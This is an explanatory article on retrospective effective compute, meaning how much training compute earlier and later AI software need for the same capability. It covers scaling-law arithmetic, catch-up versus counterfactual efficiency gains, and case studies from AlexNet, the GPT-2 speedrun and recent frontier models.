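# Retrospective effective compute: how much compute earlier and later AI software need for the same capability

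## What is effective compute, and what does it mean to measure it in retrospect?

Effective compute is the amount of computing power a developer would need to match an AI model's capability using the software of a chosen reference date. It measures what goes into the model, combining the computing power spent on it with the quality of its software. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the design of the network, the training method and the training data. Better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, so raw computing power alone understates how far AI has come since an earlier year.

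OpenAI, which introduced the measure in 2020, compared it to adjusting for inflation. A dollar did not buy the same things in 2012 and 2019, and a fixed amount of computing power accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. Just as a price index requires a base year and a choice of goods to include, effective compute requires a reference date and a choice of capabilities to compare.

### Compute, loss and the scaling curve

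A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The developer trains it on a long run of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the prediction improves. The arithmetic this takes is the training compute. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP is a quantity of work; FLOP per second is the speed of a chip.) A short formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

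C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, for about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N per token.

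The count leaves out some smaller items, such as the operations that depend on how much preceding text the network processes, but these matter little. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted more carefully for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were all within about 10% of 6ND. Their large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

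Capability is harder to measure. The simplest measure is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, or piece of text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text, so lower is better. Some researchers prefer perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

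Developers still rely on this measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal record of it and proposed it as a metric for comparing developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's record. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the text-prediction stage of training, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Much of what users value in a current model comes from that later stage, so loss is a clean measure of only part of a model's capability.

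What links compute to loss is a regularity that researchers found by experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

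- E is the irreducible loss. Text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would make some error, and no amount of compute brings the loss below E.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a network of limited size. A sets how large the penalty is and the exponent α how quickly it shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text, with B and β playing the same two roles.

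Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the three terms are roughly 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to a predicted loss of about 1.94.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger network and more text, since C ≈ 6ND ties the two together. If the developer always makes the best choice, N and D drop out of the formula and the loss depends on compute alone:

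L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

K is a constant that depends on the other constants, and γ is about 0.15 with the 2022 estimates. For one fixed set of software, this relation is a scaling curve. The curve is rather flat, since ten times as much compute removes only about 30% of the loss above E.

The curve is also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to 240 data points and got a β of about 0.37 instead of 0.28, a statistically significant difference. With the corrected exponents, a developer needs about 49 times as much compute to halve the loss above E, rather than about 91 times. The curve is less reliable still when extended beyond the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones, with up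 to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The formula predicted poorly, and its errors grew as the gap widened. Any estimate of effective compute that relies on a long extrapolation has the same weakness.

### From compute to effective compute

Two models trained with roughly the same compute can reach different losses. Gopher, an earlier model than Chinchilla, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Its predicted loss is about 1.99, against Chinchilla's 1.94. Gopher had too many parameters and too little training text for the compute it used. By the same fitted formula, a run with the best split between parameters and tokens would reach Gopher's loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the better split reduces the compute needed for that loss by about a factor of four.

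That factor is an efficiency gain, and effective compute follows from it directly:

effective compute = efficiency gain × actual compute

The AI research group Epoch AI explains the definition with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Existing software forms a line that rises to the right. An innovation, such as a better way to filter training data, shifts the line to the left because each level of capability now takes less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain. At the reference date, the gain is 1 by definition, so effective compute equals actual compute. Cheaper or faster chips don't count toward the gain because they let a developer run more operations, which are already included in actual compute.

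The definition relies on the strong assumption that a model's capability depends only on the product of training compute and software efficiency. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets capability equal to F(A·C), where C is training compute, A is the software multiplier (unrelated to the constant A in the loss formula) and F is an unspecified function. A hundredfold increase in compute with unchanged software should then produce the same capability as a hundredfold increase in software efficiency with unchanged compute, or a tenfold increase in each. If the assumption is roughly right, a single number summarises both inputs. Effective compute can still be calculated if the assumption is badly wrong, but it no longer determines what a model can do.

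The term "effective compute" goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then both at OpenAI. They wanted to know how much more effective compute the largest AI experiments had in 2018 than in 2012. They imagined someone scaling up the models of 2012 until they matched the capabilities of 2018. This person may use more compute, the extra parameters that come with it, the extra data needed to avoid overfitting (memorising examples instead of learning from them) and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The efficiency gain is the compute this scaling would take, divided by the compute that the same capability took in 2018.

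They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a very large amount of compute, but dropped this definition because nobody can observe the answer. They suggested that the nearest observable substitute would be a group of clever physicists and mathematicians who did not know modern machine learning and worked without access to its results, but this experiment would be very expensive. The definition they chose does not depend on the imaginary team's ingenuity, which makes the question much more tractable.

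It leaves some room for dispute over what counts as tuning. Chinchilla's main change was to choose a different pair of values for N and D. The imaginary 2012-style developer is allowed to make that change if it counts as tuning, but not if it counts as a discovery. By the calculation above, the choice of label changes the answer for Gopher by a factor of about four.

Hernandez and Brown then estimated how much effective compute had grown between 2012 and 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. They multiplied this by 25 to account for better software, because a 2018 image classifier matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, with one twenty-fifth of the training compute (by 2019 the factor was 44). This gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They described this part of their work as more speculative than the rest.

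Hernandez and Brown's estimate, the first published for effective compute, didn't match their own definition. They defined effective compute by the compute that 2012 software would need to reach 2018 capabilities, but their factor of 25 is based on the compute that 2018 software needs to reach a 2012 capability. They were aware of the mismatch and thought 25 was probably too low for this purpose, partly because it leaves out the advances that made new capabilities possible.

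### The two retrospective questions

A retrospective measurement compares the software of two past dates, and it can run in either direction. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* uses 2020 and 2024 as an example. One can ask how much more compute 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance, or how much less compute 2024 algorithms need to match 2020 performance. The post warns that people often conflate the two questions, even though the answers may differ, especially over longer periods.

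The catch-up gain compares earlier and later software at the old capability. It is the compute an earlier model used, divided by the compute later software needs to match that model. The counterfactual gain compares them at the new capability. It is the compute the earlier software would have needed to match a later model, divided by the compute the later model used.

A little notation shows how they are related. Let C_old(L) be the compute that the earlier software needs to reach a loss of L, and C_new(L) the compute that the later software needs. If the earlier model reached a loss of L₁ and the later one a lower loss of L₂, and each sits on the scaling curve of its own date, then:

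catch-up gain = C_old(L₁) / C_new(L₁)

counterfactual gain = C_old(L₂) / C_new(L₂)

Both are compute ratios, shown as the horizontal distance between two scaling curves on a graph with a logarithmic compute axis. They differ only in whether one measures that distance at the capability level of the earlier model or the later one.

This difference matters in practice because only the catch-up gain can be observed directly. The earlier model already exists, and its training compute is known or can be estimated. Eventually a later model reaches the same capability with less. An analyst can measure the gain by searching the public record or by training a small model with current methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the first approach. It groups models with similar estimated capability, starts from the earliest one with known training compute, and then picks out each later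 model that used less compute than any before it. Every point in such a comparison is a model that somebody built, though the record is incomplete and the capability scores are debatable.

Measuring the counterfactual gain directly requires a training run that nobody made. No developer in 2012 used the compute of 2018, let alone many times that amount, to train an AlexNet-style network. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that one cannot tell from data on existing models what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 by a factor of ten with the techniques of its time. There is usually no good reason to make such a run afterwards, since it would cost more than the later model did and produce nothing new. The standard alternative, which Hernandez and Brown suggested in 2020, is to train several smaller models with the old software, fit a scaling curve and extrapolate it to the level of the later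 model. The accuracy of the result then depends on the accuracy of the extrapolation.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the calculation with invented figures. An AI company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses the scaling curve for its 2025 software to estimate how much compute that software would need to match the 2026 model's performance, say 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a counterfactual gain of about 3. Actual compute tripled over the year and software contributed another factor of about 3, so effective compute grew tenfold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains inside AI companies rest on calculations of this kind. A company is in a much better position to do this than an outsider because it has its own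 old software and scaling curves, and the extrapolation over a single year is short.

### When both questions have the same answer

Suppose later software needs a tenth as much compute as earlier software to reach any given level of capability. An earlier developer trained a model with 10^23 FLOP, and a later developer trained a better one with 10^24 FLOP.

| Level of capability | Earlier software needs | Later software needs | Ratio |
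|---|---|---|---|
| That of the earlier model | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10 (catch-up gain) |
| Halfway between the two | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10 |
| That of the later model | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10 (counterfactual gain) |

With the later software, 10^24 FLOP achieves the same capability as 10^25 FLOP did with the earlier software. The later model's effective compute is therefore 10^25 FLOP in the units of the earlier date. Between the two models, actual compute grew by a factor of 10 and effective compute by a factor of 100. The catch-up gain and the counterfactual gain are both 10, so an analyst could measure the first and use it in place of the second.

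On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, the two scaling curves are parallel and one power of ten apart. If the earlier curve is L = E + K/C^γ, the later one is L = E + K/(10C)^γ. The new software has exactly the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, and it changes neither the irreducible loss E nor the exponent γ. This is a claim about how software improves, and experiments can contradict it.

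When the curves are not parallel, the ratio changes from row to row, so the two gains differ. The gain could be 10 at the earlier model's level of performance and 100 at the later model's, and both figures would be correct. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where new software needs only C/f(C) to match old software that uses C. A phrase like "ten times as efficient" is incomplete unless it comes with an amount of compute or an equivalent level of performance.

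### Who uses the measure

Forecasters use effective compute because it lets them extrapolate one quantity instead of two. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and if software becomes ten times as efficient, it grows 50-fold. This gap compounds quickly, so forecasts depend heavily on the software estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in effective compute from the text-prediction stage of training alone at more than tenfold a year. Researchers who ask whether AI could speed up its own development also need to estimate the rate of software progress. In the models that Davidson discusses, a key parameter is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth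 rate of the research effort behind it.

People who work on AI governance tend to worry that a capability that once took a giant data centre will come within reach of many more actors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the compute needed falls about threefold a year, and calculates that a training run which needed 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. An agreement that monitors only the largest clusters would miss such a run. The catch-up gain is useful here because it measures how much less compute an existing capability needs over time. A forecaster who wants to know how much software has contributed at the frontier needs the counterfactual gain, and can safely use the catch-up figure instead only if the curves are close to parallel.

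## How much less compute does an old capability need with later software?

The catch-up gain is the one that can be measured directly, because in some fields of computing the old programs still exist and researchers can run them next to the new ones.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. The field has used one standard file format since the early 1990s, so a solver from 1996 can still read a modern problem. The researchers gave 200 problems to three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. They ran each solver once on a 1999 PC and once on a 2019 server.

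| Average number of problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

Twenty years of software progress helped about as much as twenty years of hardware progress. The best new solver solved 106 problems on the 1999 PC, while the best old solver solved 93 on the 2019 server. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solves it, the total was 124 both for new software on the old PC and for old software on the new server.

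The test counts solved problems rather than compute, so it doesn't show how many times more efficient the solvers became. It also shows how hard it is to separate software from the machine it runs on. The winner of a 2019 solver competition solved only 77 problems on the old PC, the fewest of the three new solvers, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Moving to the new machine took one old solver from 37 solved problems to 93, but another only from 73 to 76. Fichte and colleagues also warn that a different set of problems could give a different result. They chose problems that were neither hopeless for the old solvers nor trivial for the new ones.

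Commercial software gives a longer record. Hernandez and Brown describe a comparison of successive releases of mixed-integer solvers, which companies use for planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. On 1,892 problems and fixed hardware, the software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. Hardware improved about 1,500-fold over the same period, far less than the software. However, the head of a company that sells such solvers designed the benchmark, and he had an interest in showing a large improvement.

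### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown applied the same idea to neural networks in their own experiment, which measured the 25-fold and 44-fold gains mentioned earlier.

1. They fixed a target, the accuracy of AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images.
2. They took public re-implementations of about a dozen later classifiers and trained them from scratch, mostly with the recommended settings.
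3. For each classifier they noted how many epochs (full passes through the training images) it needed to match AlexNet. Multiplying the operations per image by the images per epoch and the number of epochs gives the training compute.
4. At each date they kept only the classifier with the lowest compute so far, and measured how fast this minimum fell.

Training AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. To match its performance, GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less compute, ShuffleNet (2017) 21 times less and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less. The compute requirement halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Most of EfficientNet's gain came from needing 22 times fewer epochs, and each epoch also took half as many operations.

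The researchers also tested other targets. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier from 2015, halved every 17 months, which is nearly the same rate. The compute needed for machine translation fell much faster. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. That earlier system was an ensemble, though, which combines the outputs of several networks and uses a lot of extra compute for a little more accuracy.

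These networks were tiny by current standards, so the rates measured on them shouldn't be applied to today's language models. Researchers still use the method, and it still has the same problems.

### Retraining GPT-2

GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, has become the standard benchmark for measuring these reductions in compute in language modelling, as AlexNet is in image recognition. Its versions range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and volunteers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute.

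The best-documented effort is modded-nanogpt, a public "speedrun" contest. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on unseen web text is at most 3.28. They may change almost anything except the stream of training text, and they must submit enough repeat runs to show that their result was not luck. The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's May 2024 retraining of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. By early 2025, contestants reached the target in 3 minutes, using 0.73 billion training tokens instead of 10 billion.

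METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records up to March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. SuanNi reports in *Recursive AI's First Results* that in June 2026 the best human entry took 79.7 seconds and an entry by an automated research system from the company Recursive took 77.5 seconds.

The contest measures time, not FLOP, so a faster run could use just as many operations. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 post by Hans Gundlach, estimates the operations behind each record and finds that changes other than using fewer operations have made runs only about 1.1 times faster since 2024. The 31-fold speedup is therefore close to a catch-up gain in training compute.

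The period the gain belongs to is much less clear. A factor of 31 in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but software in general did not improve that fast. The 2024 starting point was a plain copy of an old design, and the first twenty records mostly added techniques that researchers elsewhere had already published. METR sorted the records by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas that contestants invented for 1.6. Gundlach treats the whole gain as progress since GPT-2 and spreads it over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. That seems to me the better reading of what the contest measures, and the rate is close to the one for image classifiers.

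The contest also keeps the training text fixed, so it leaves out gains from better data. Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, after training on under 10 billion tokens, while the original probably processed about 100 billion. Counting that tenfold difference as software progress, Gundlach calculates a gain of about 300-fold since 2019, or 2.2-fold a year. The tenfold figure is rough because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2.

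The drop in cost for GPT-2 looks much larger. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, January 2026) describes a run of nanochat, a compact training program, that beats the largest GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks. OpenAI's original run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week and would have cost about $43,000. The nanochat run took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73. Karpathy attributes this 600-fold reduction over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, to the combined effect of improvements in hardware, low-level code, training methods and data.

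Part of the 600-fold fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware. Gundlach compares advertised peak speeds and rental prices and finds that a dollar bought roughly ten times as many operations on an H100 in 2024 as on a TPU v3 in 2019. Dividing 600 by 10 leaves a factor of about 60 for everything else, or 1.8-fold a year. Even this remainder is not purely a saving in FLOP. Karpathy's earlier retraining, in 2024, cost $672 and used about a third as many operations as the original. After allowing for that and for cheaper hardware, Gundlach is left with a factor of a little over 2, probably because the newer code used the chips more fully. The inputs could be off by a factor of four, however, so there might be nothing left to explain.

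### A line through the cheapest models

Analysts can retrain small models, but near the frontier they have to rely on models that companies have already built. They choose a capability level, such as a score of 30 on some index, and pick out the models that reached it with successively less compute. They then fit a straight line to these models, plotting compute on a logarithmic axis against time, and its slope gives the yearly rate at which the requirement fell. They repeat this for other levels and average the slopes.

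An analysis from December 2025 estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability level fell, using models released between 2023 and 2025. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which is an average of ten benchmarks. The results varied greatly between capability levels. The median was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted mean, in which the author gave more weight to levels with better data, was nearly 60-fold.

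| Index score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

A 30,000-fold gain in training efficiency in one year is implausible. Each line has only two to eight models, sometimes released within a few weeks of each other, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute. The method counts this difference as a week of progress, although the two companies' training already differed in efficiency.

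A critic argued that the result depended entirely on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both known for brute-force training. The author reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold, and the critic conceded the point. The median is more sensitive to which compute estimates are included. It drops to 13-fold with only the most reliable ones and rises to 70-fold with all of them. Errors in those estimates do not cancel out, because the method picks the model that used the least compute at each date and so tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave 200-fold a year because of a couple of such mistakes.

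*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied the same procedure to a different capability index and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Its researchers considered the method unreliable and put the result in an appendix. Epoch AI takes a similar view, treating the extreme slopes as obvious outliers and paying more attention to the median.

Comparing two models from one developer avoids some of these problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and did better on benchmarks. That is an 11-fold reduction, or more than 40-fold a year at a constant pace. The smaller model wrote about seven times as much text to answer the index's questions, so it made up for some of its lower training compute with more inference compute. But the two models'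 performance was already very close before the later stages of training that teach a model to reason at length, which suggests that the longer answers don't fully explain the result.

So there seems to have been a decline much faster than the 1.6-fold a year from the GPT-2 speedrun. The two figures measure different things. Speedrun contestants have to keep the old training text and can only lower the loss on it. Developers of commercial models can also buy better data, add post-training and distil a larger model (train a small one on its outputs). All of these raise benchmark scores, and some raise them more than they raise general ability.

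### Equal compute, five years apart

Epoch AI compares two models directly instead of fitting a line to a handful of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in August 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

Here the compute is equal and the capability differs, so the pair alone does not give a compute ratio. Epoch AI uses the relation between training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's GPT models that do not reason before answering to estimate how much extra compute the higher score would have taken without better software. The estimated gain is 2- to 5-fold a year, which compounds to between about 30-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years.

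The estimate starts from two real models, as a catch-up comparison does, but it also uses a scaling curve in place of a training run that nobody did. Because gpt-oss-20b can reason before it answers, some of the improvement may again come from inference compute.

### When the old model wasted compute

The catch-up gain divides by what the later software needs, but it starts from what the earlier developer happened to spend. If the earlier developer spent more than necessary, the gain comes out too high. One can write the measured gain as a product:

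C_used / C_new(L₁) = [C_used / C_old(L₁)] × [C_old(L₁) / C_new(L₁)]

C_used is the compute used for the old model, and C_old(L₁) is the least compute the old software needed to reach the same loss. The first bracket measures waste, and the second measures the improvement in software. The first bracket equals 1 only if the old developer wasted no compute.

AlexNet shows how easily wasted training can inflate the measured gain. Hernandez and Brown trained it for 90 epochs, but it had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62, and the last 28 added 0.3 percentage points. If the original developers had stopped at 62 epochs, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, with no change to any later classifier.

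GPT-2 is a larger example. OpenAI seems to have trained it on the same text about ten times, although models generally learn more from new text than from repeated text. Gundlach thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 with much less compute by using a larger dataset of the same quality and making fewer passes over it. Better text alone might explain a factor of 2 to 4 of the tenfold gain from data.

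In the December 2025 analysis, the waste comes from missing data. GPT-4, which scores 21.5 on the index, is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models that used less compute had almost certainly passed 5 before it, but they lack either a compute estimate or an index score. The line for 5 therefore starts with a model that was far more capable, and used far more compute, than a score of 5 required. Closed models cause the same problem at higher scores. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3 and may have reached Grok 3's level with less compute, but outsiders do not know how much o1 used.

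Some compute that looks wasted reflects what developers had yet to learn, not a measurement error. Gopher used about four times as much compute as it needed because of its poor split between parameters and text, but its developers did not know the better split at the time, and finding it took research. That factor of four should count in an estimate of how much developers have learned, but not in an estimate of the gains from new architectures and training methods. The distinction hardly matters for estimating how much compute an old capability needs today, because that amount is the same either way.

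### Knowing the target in advance

The earlier developer was trying to build the best model possible, while the later one knows exactly what score to match and can tune for it.

The speedrun is an extreme case of this. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) recounts how three students set a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026. They tried a couple of dozen ideas from recent research, and most made things worse. Several new optimisers (the rules for updating a network's parameters) failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to become effective, and the whole run is shorter than that. Changes to the training schedule failed because earlier contestants had hand-tuned the last 200 steps, which largely decide whether a run gets under the target loss of 3.28. The idea that worked let the students drop 30 steps and save about 0.6 seconds. For comparison, the previous record code took about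 4 seconds longer on a rented machine with the same type of chip than on the official machine.

A recipe this specialised may not work as well elsewhere. One check comes from October 2024, when the record was about 12 minutes, a nearly fourfold speedup. The organisers scaled that recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version at the time. Much of the gain therefore carried over, but not all of it. The many records since then have tuned the recipe further for the small model, and Karpathy found that some of the contest's techniques did not help nanochat.

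For image classifiers, the bias instead understated the gain, because developers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. Many of them reached that level at exactly epoch 31, when the standard settings cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual one, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy. Further tuning to reach AlexNet's level sooner would probably have raised the measured gain more.

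### The choice of threshold

The rate also depends on which capability the analyst picks and how long ago a model first reached it. Some of the variation between thresholds is real, because certain improvements save more at larger amounts of compute, but much of it has to do with timing. OpenAI compared AI research to the "tick-tock" pattern in chip-making, where a company first gets a new capability to work at great expense and then refines it. Three months after its Dota 2 system beat the world champions, OpenAI trained a better one with a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall more than 600-fold.

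Such a pace cannot last, since the easiest savings come first. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, the target with the longest record, fell by only 1.7-fold a year over seven years. The lines for the strongest recent models cover only months, so they probably cover the steepest part of the decline. They give a reasonable estimate of how soon a second or third developer will have enough compute for a new capability, but they are unreliable for predicting the compute it will need in ten years.

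## How much compute would old software have needed to match a later model?

Nobody trained the old software up to the later model's level, so an analyst has to estimate from smaller runs how much compute that would have taken. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the later model's loss, or its score on some other test.
2. Take models of several sizes that all used the old software, and fit a scaling curve to their compute and loss.
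3. Extend the curve to the later model's loss and read off the compute.
4. Divide by the compute the later model used.

In the invented example from Davidson, the 2025 software would need 10^26 FLOP to match a 2026 model that used 3 × 10^25, a gain of about 3. Step 3 there extends the curve to ten times the compute of the company's best 2025 model. Davidson, who is only guessing that AI companies calculate their gains this way, thinks they probably do so every few months, in which case each extension would be much shorter. (For forecasts in which the supply of chips stays fixed, he proposes a second version that gives the later software only the earlier amount of compute.)

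Outsiders can attempt a rougher estimate with public models. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three model families, including Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, so each has its own scaling curve. On the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, the comment finds a more than tenfold gain in compute efficiency without distillation or synthetic data (text written by other models).

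Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained their own models. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Because the training text varied, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, which made the results noisier. A run of 10^26 FLOP is ten million times larger than their largest, so applying their curves to frontier models would require extrapolating far beyond their data.

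### Reading the compute off the curve

Step 3 means solving the scaling curve for compute. If the old software follows L = E + K/C^γ, then:

C = (K / (L − E))^(1/γ)

The old model, with loss L₁ and compute C₁, is on the same curve. Dividing the compute for the later model's loss L₂ by C₁ removes the constant K:

C_old(L₂) / C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

Suppose the old model's loss is 0.30 above the irreducible loss, about where the 2022 formula puts Gopher, and the later model's is 0.27 above it, a ratio of 1.11. To match the later model, the old software would have needed the old model's compute multiplied by this ratio to the power of 1/γ. With γ = 0.15, the power is 6.7 and the old software would have needed 2.0 times as much compute. With γ = 0.05, the power is 20 and it would have needed 8.2 times as much. If the later model actually used twice as much compute as the old one, the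 counterfactual gain is 1.0 with γ = 0.15, meaning no software progress, and 4.1 with γ = 0.05.

The estimate also depends on the irreducible loss, E, which nobody can observe directly. If E is 0.1 higher than the analyst thought, the two models are only 0.20 and 0.17 above it. The same improvement then removes a larger share of the remaining loss, and with γ = 0.15 it takes 3.0 times the compute instead of 2.0.

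That last figure comes from changing E while keeping γ fixed, which a real analysis would not do. Both constants come from fitting one curve to the same set of runs, so raising E also changes the best-fitting γ. Suppose the old software's runs cover a hundredfold range of compute, over which the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.30 above the original E. If E is 0.1 higher, the loss above it must fall from 0.50 to 0.20 over that range, which requires a γ of about 0.20 and brings the answer back down to 2.3.

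| Irreducible loss | γ | Old and later loss above it | Compute needed, relative to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.30 and 0.27 | 2.0 times |
| Original | 0.05 | 0.30 and 0.27 | 8.2 times |
| 0.1 higher | 0.15 | 0.20 and 0.17 | 3.0 times |
| 0.1 higher, refitted | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.17 | 2.3 times |

The refit removes most of the disagreement, but only because the extension is short. The original and refitted curves agree at both ends of the data and differ by less than 0.01 in the middle, so only precise measurements could tell them apart there. Beyond the data they separate quickly. For a later model whose loss is 0.15 above the original E, the original curve gives about 100 times the old compute and the refitted curve gives about 1,100 times. For a model at 0.10 above, the original curve gives about 1,500 times, while on the refitted curve no amount of compute is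 enough.

The exponent γ matters even in Davidson's example, which is in the safer range. If γ is 0.15 and the curve reaches the 2026 model at 10^26 FLOP, the loss above E falls by about 29%. With γ at 0.18, close to the value from the replication of the Chinchilla study, the same fall would take only 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the gain would be 2.3 instead of 3.3.

Small errors in the measured loss grow in the same way. If the later model's true loss is 0.267 above E and the analyst measures 0.270, the estimate of required compute is about 7% too low with γ = 0.15 and 20% too low with γ = 0.05. An error in the later model's compute is easier to handle, because using twice the true value halves the estimated gain.

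The scaling exponent for old software needs to be fitted to that software's own runs, even if there are few of them, because the exponent for newer models may differ. Changes to the network's design, such as enlarging it during training, altered the exponent in the experiments in Wilson (2026), *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*.

### What the extended curve assumes

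The calculation assumes that the old software would behave at large scale as it did at small scale. The standard loss formula predicted poorly when researchers extended it to 50 times the compute of the runs they had fitted it to. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many software changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

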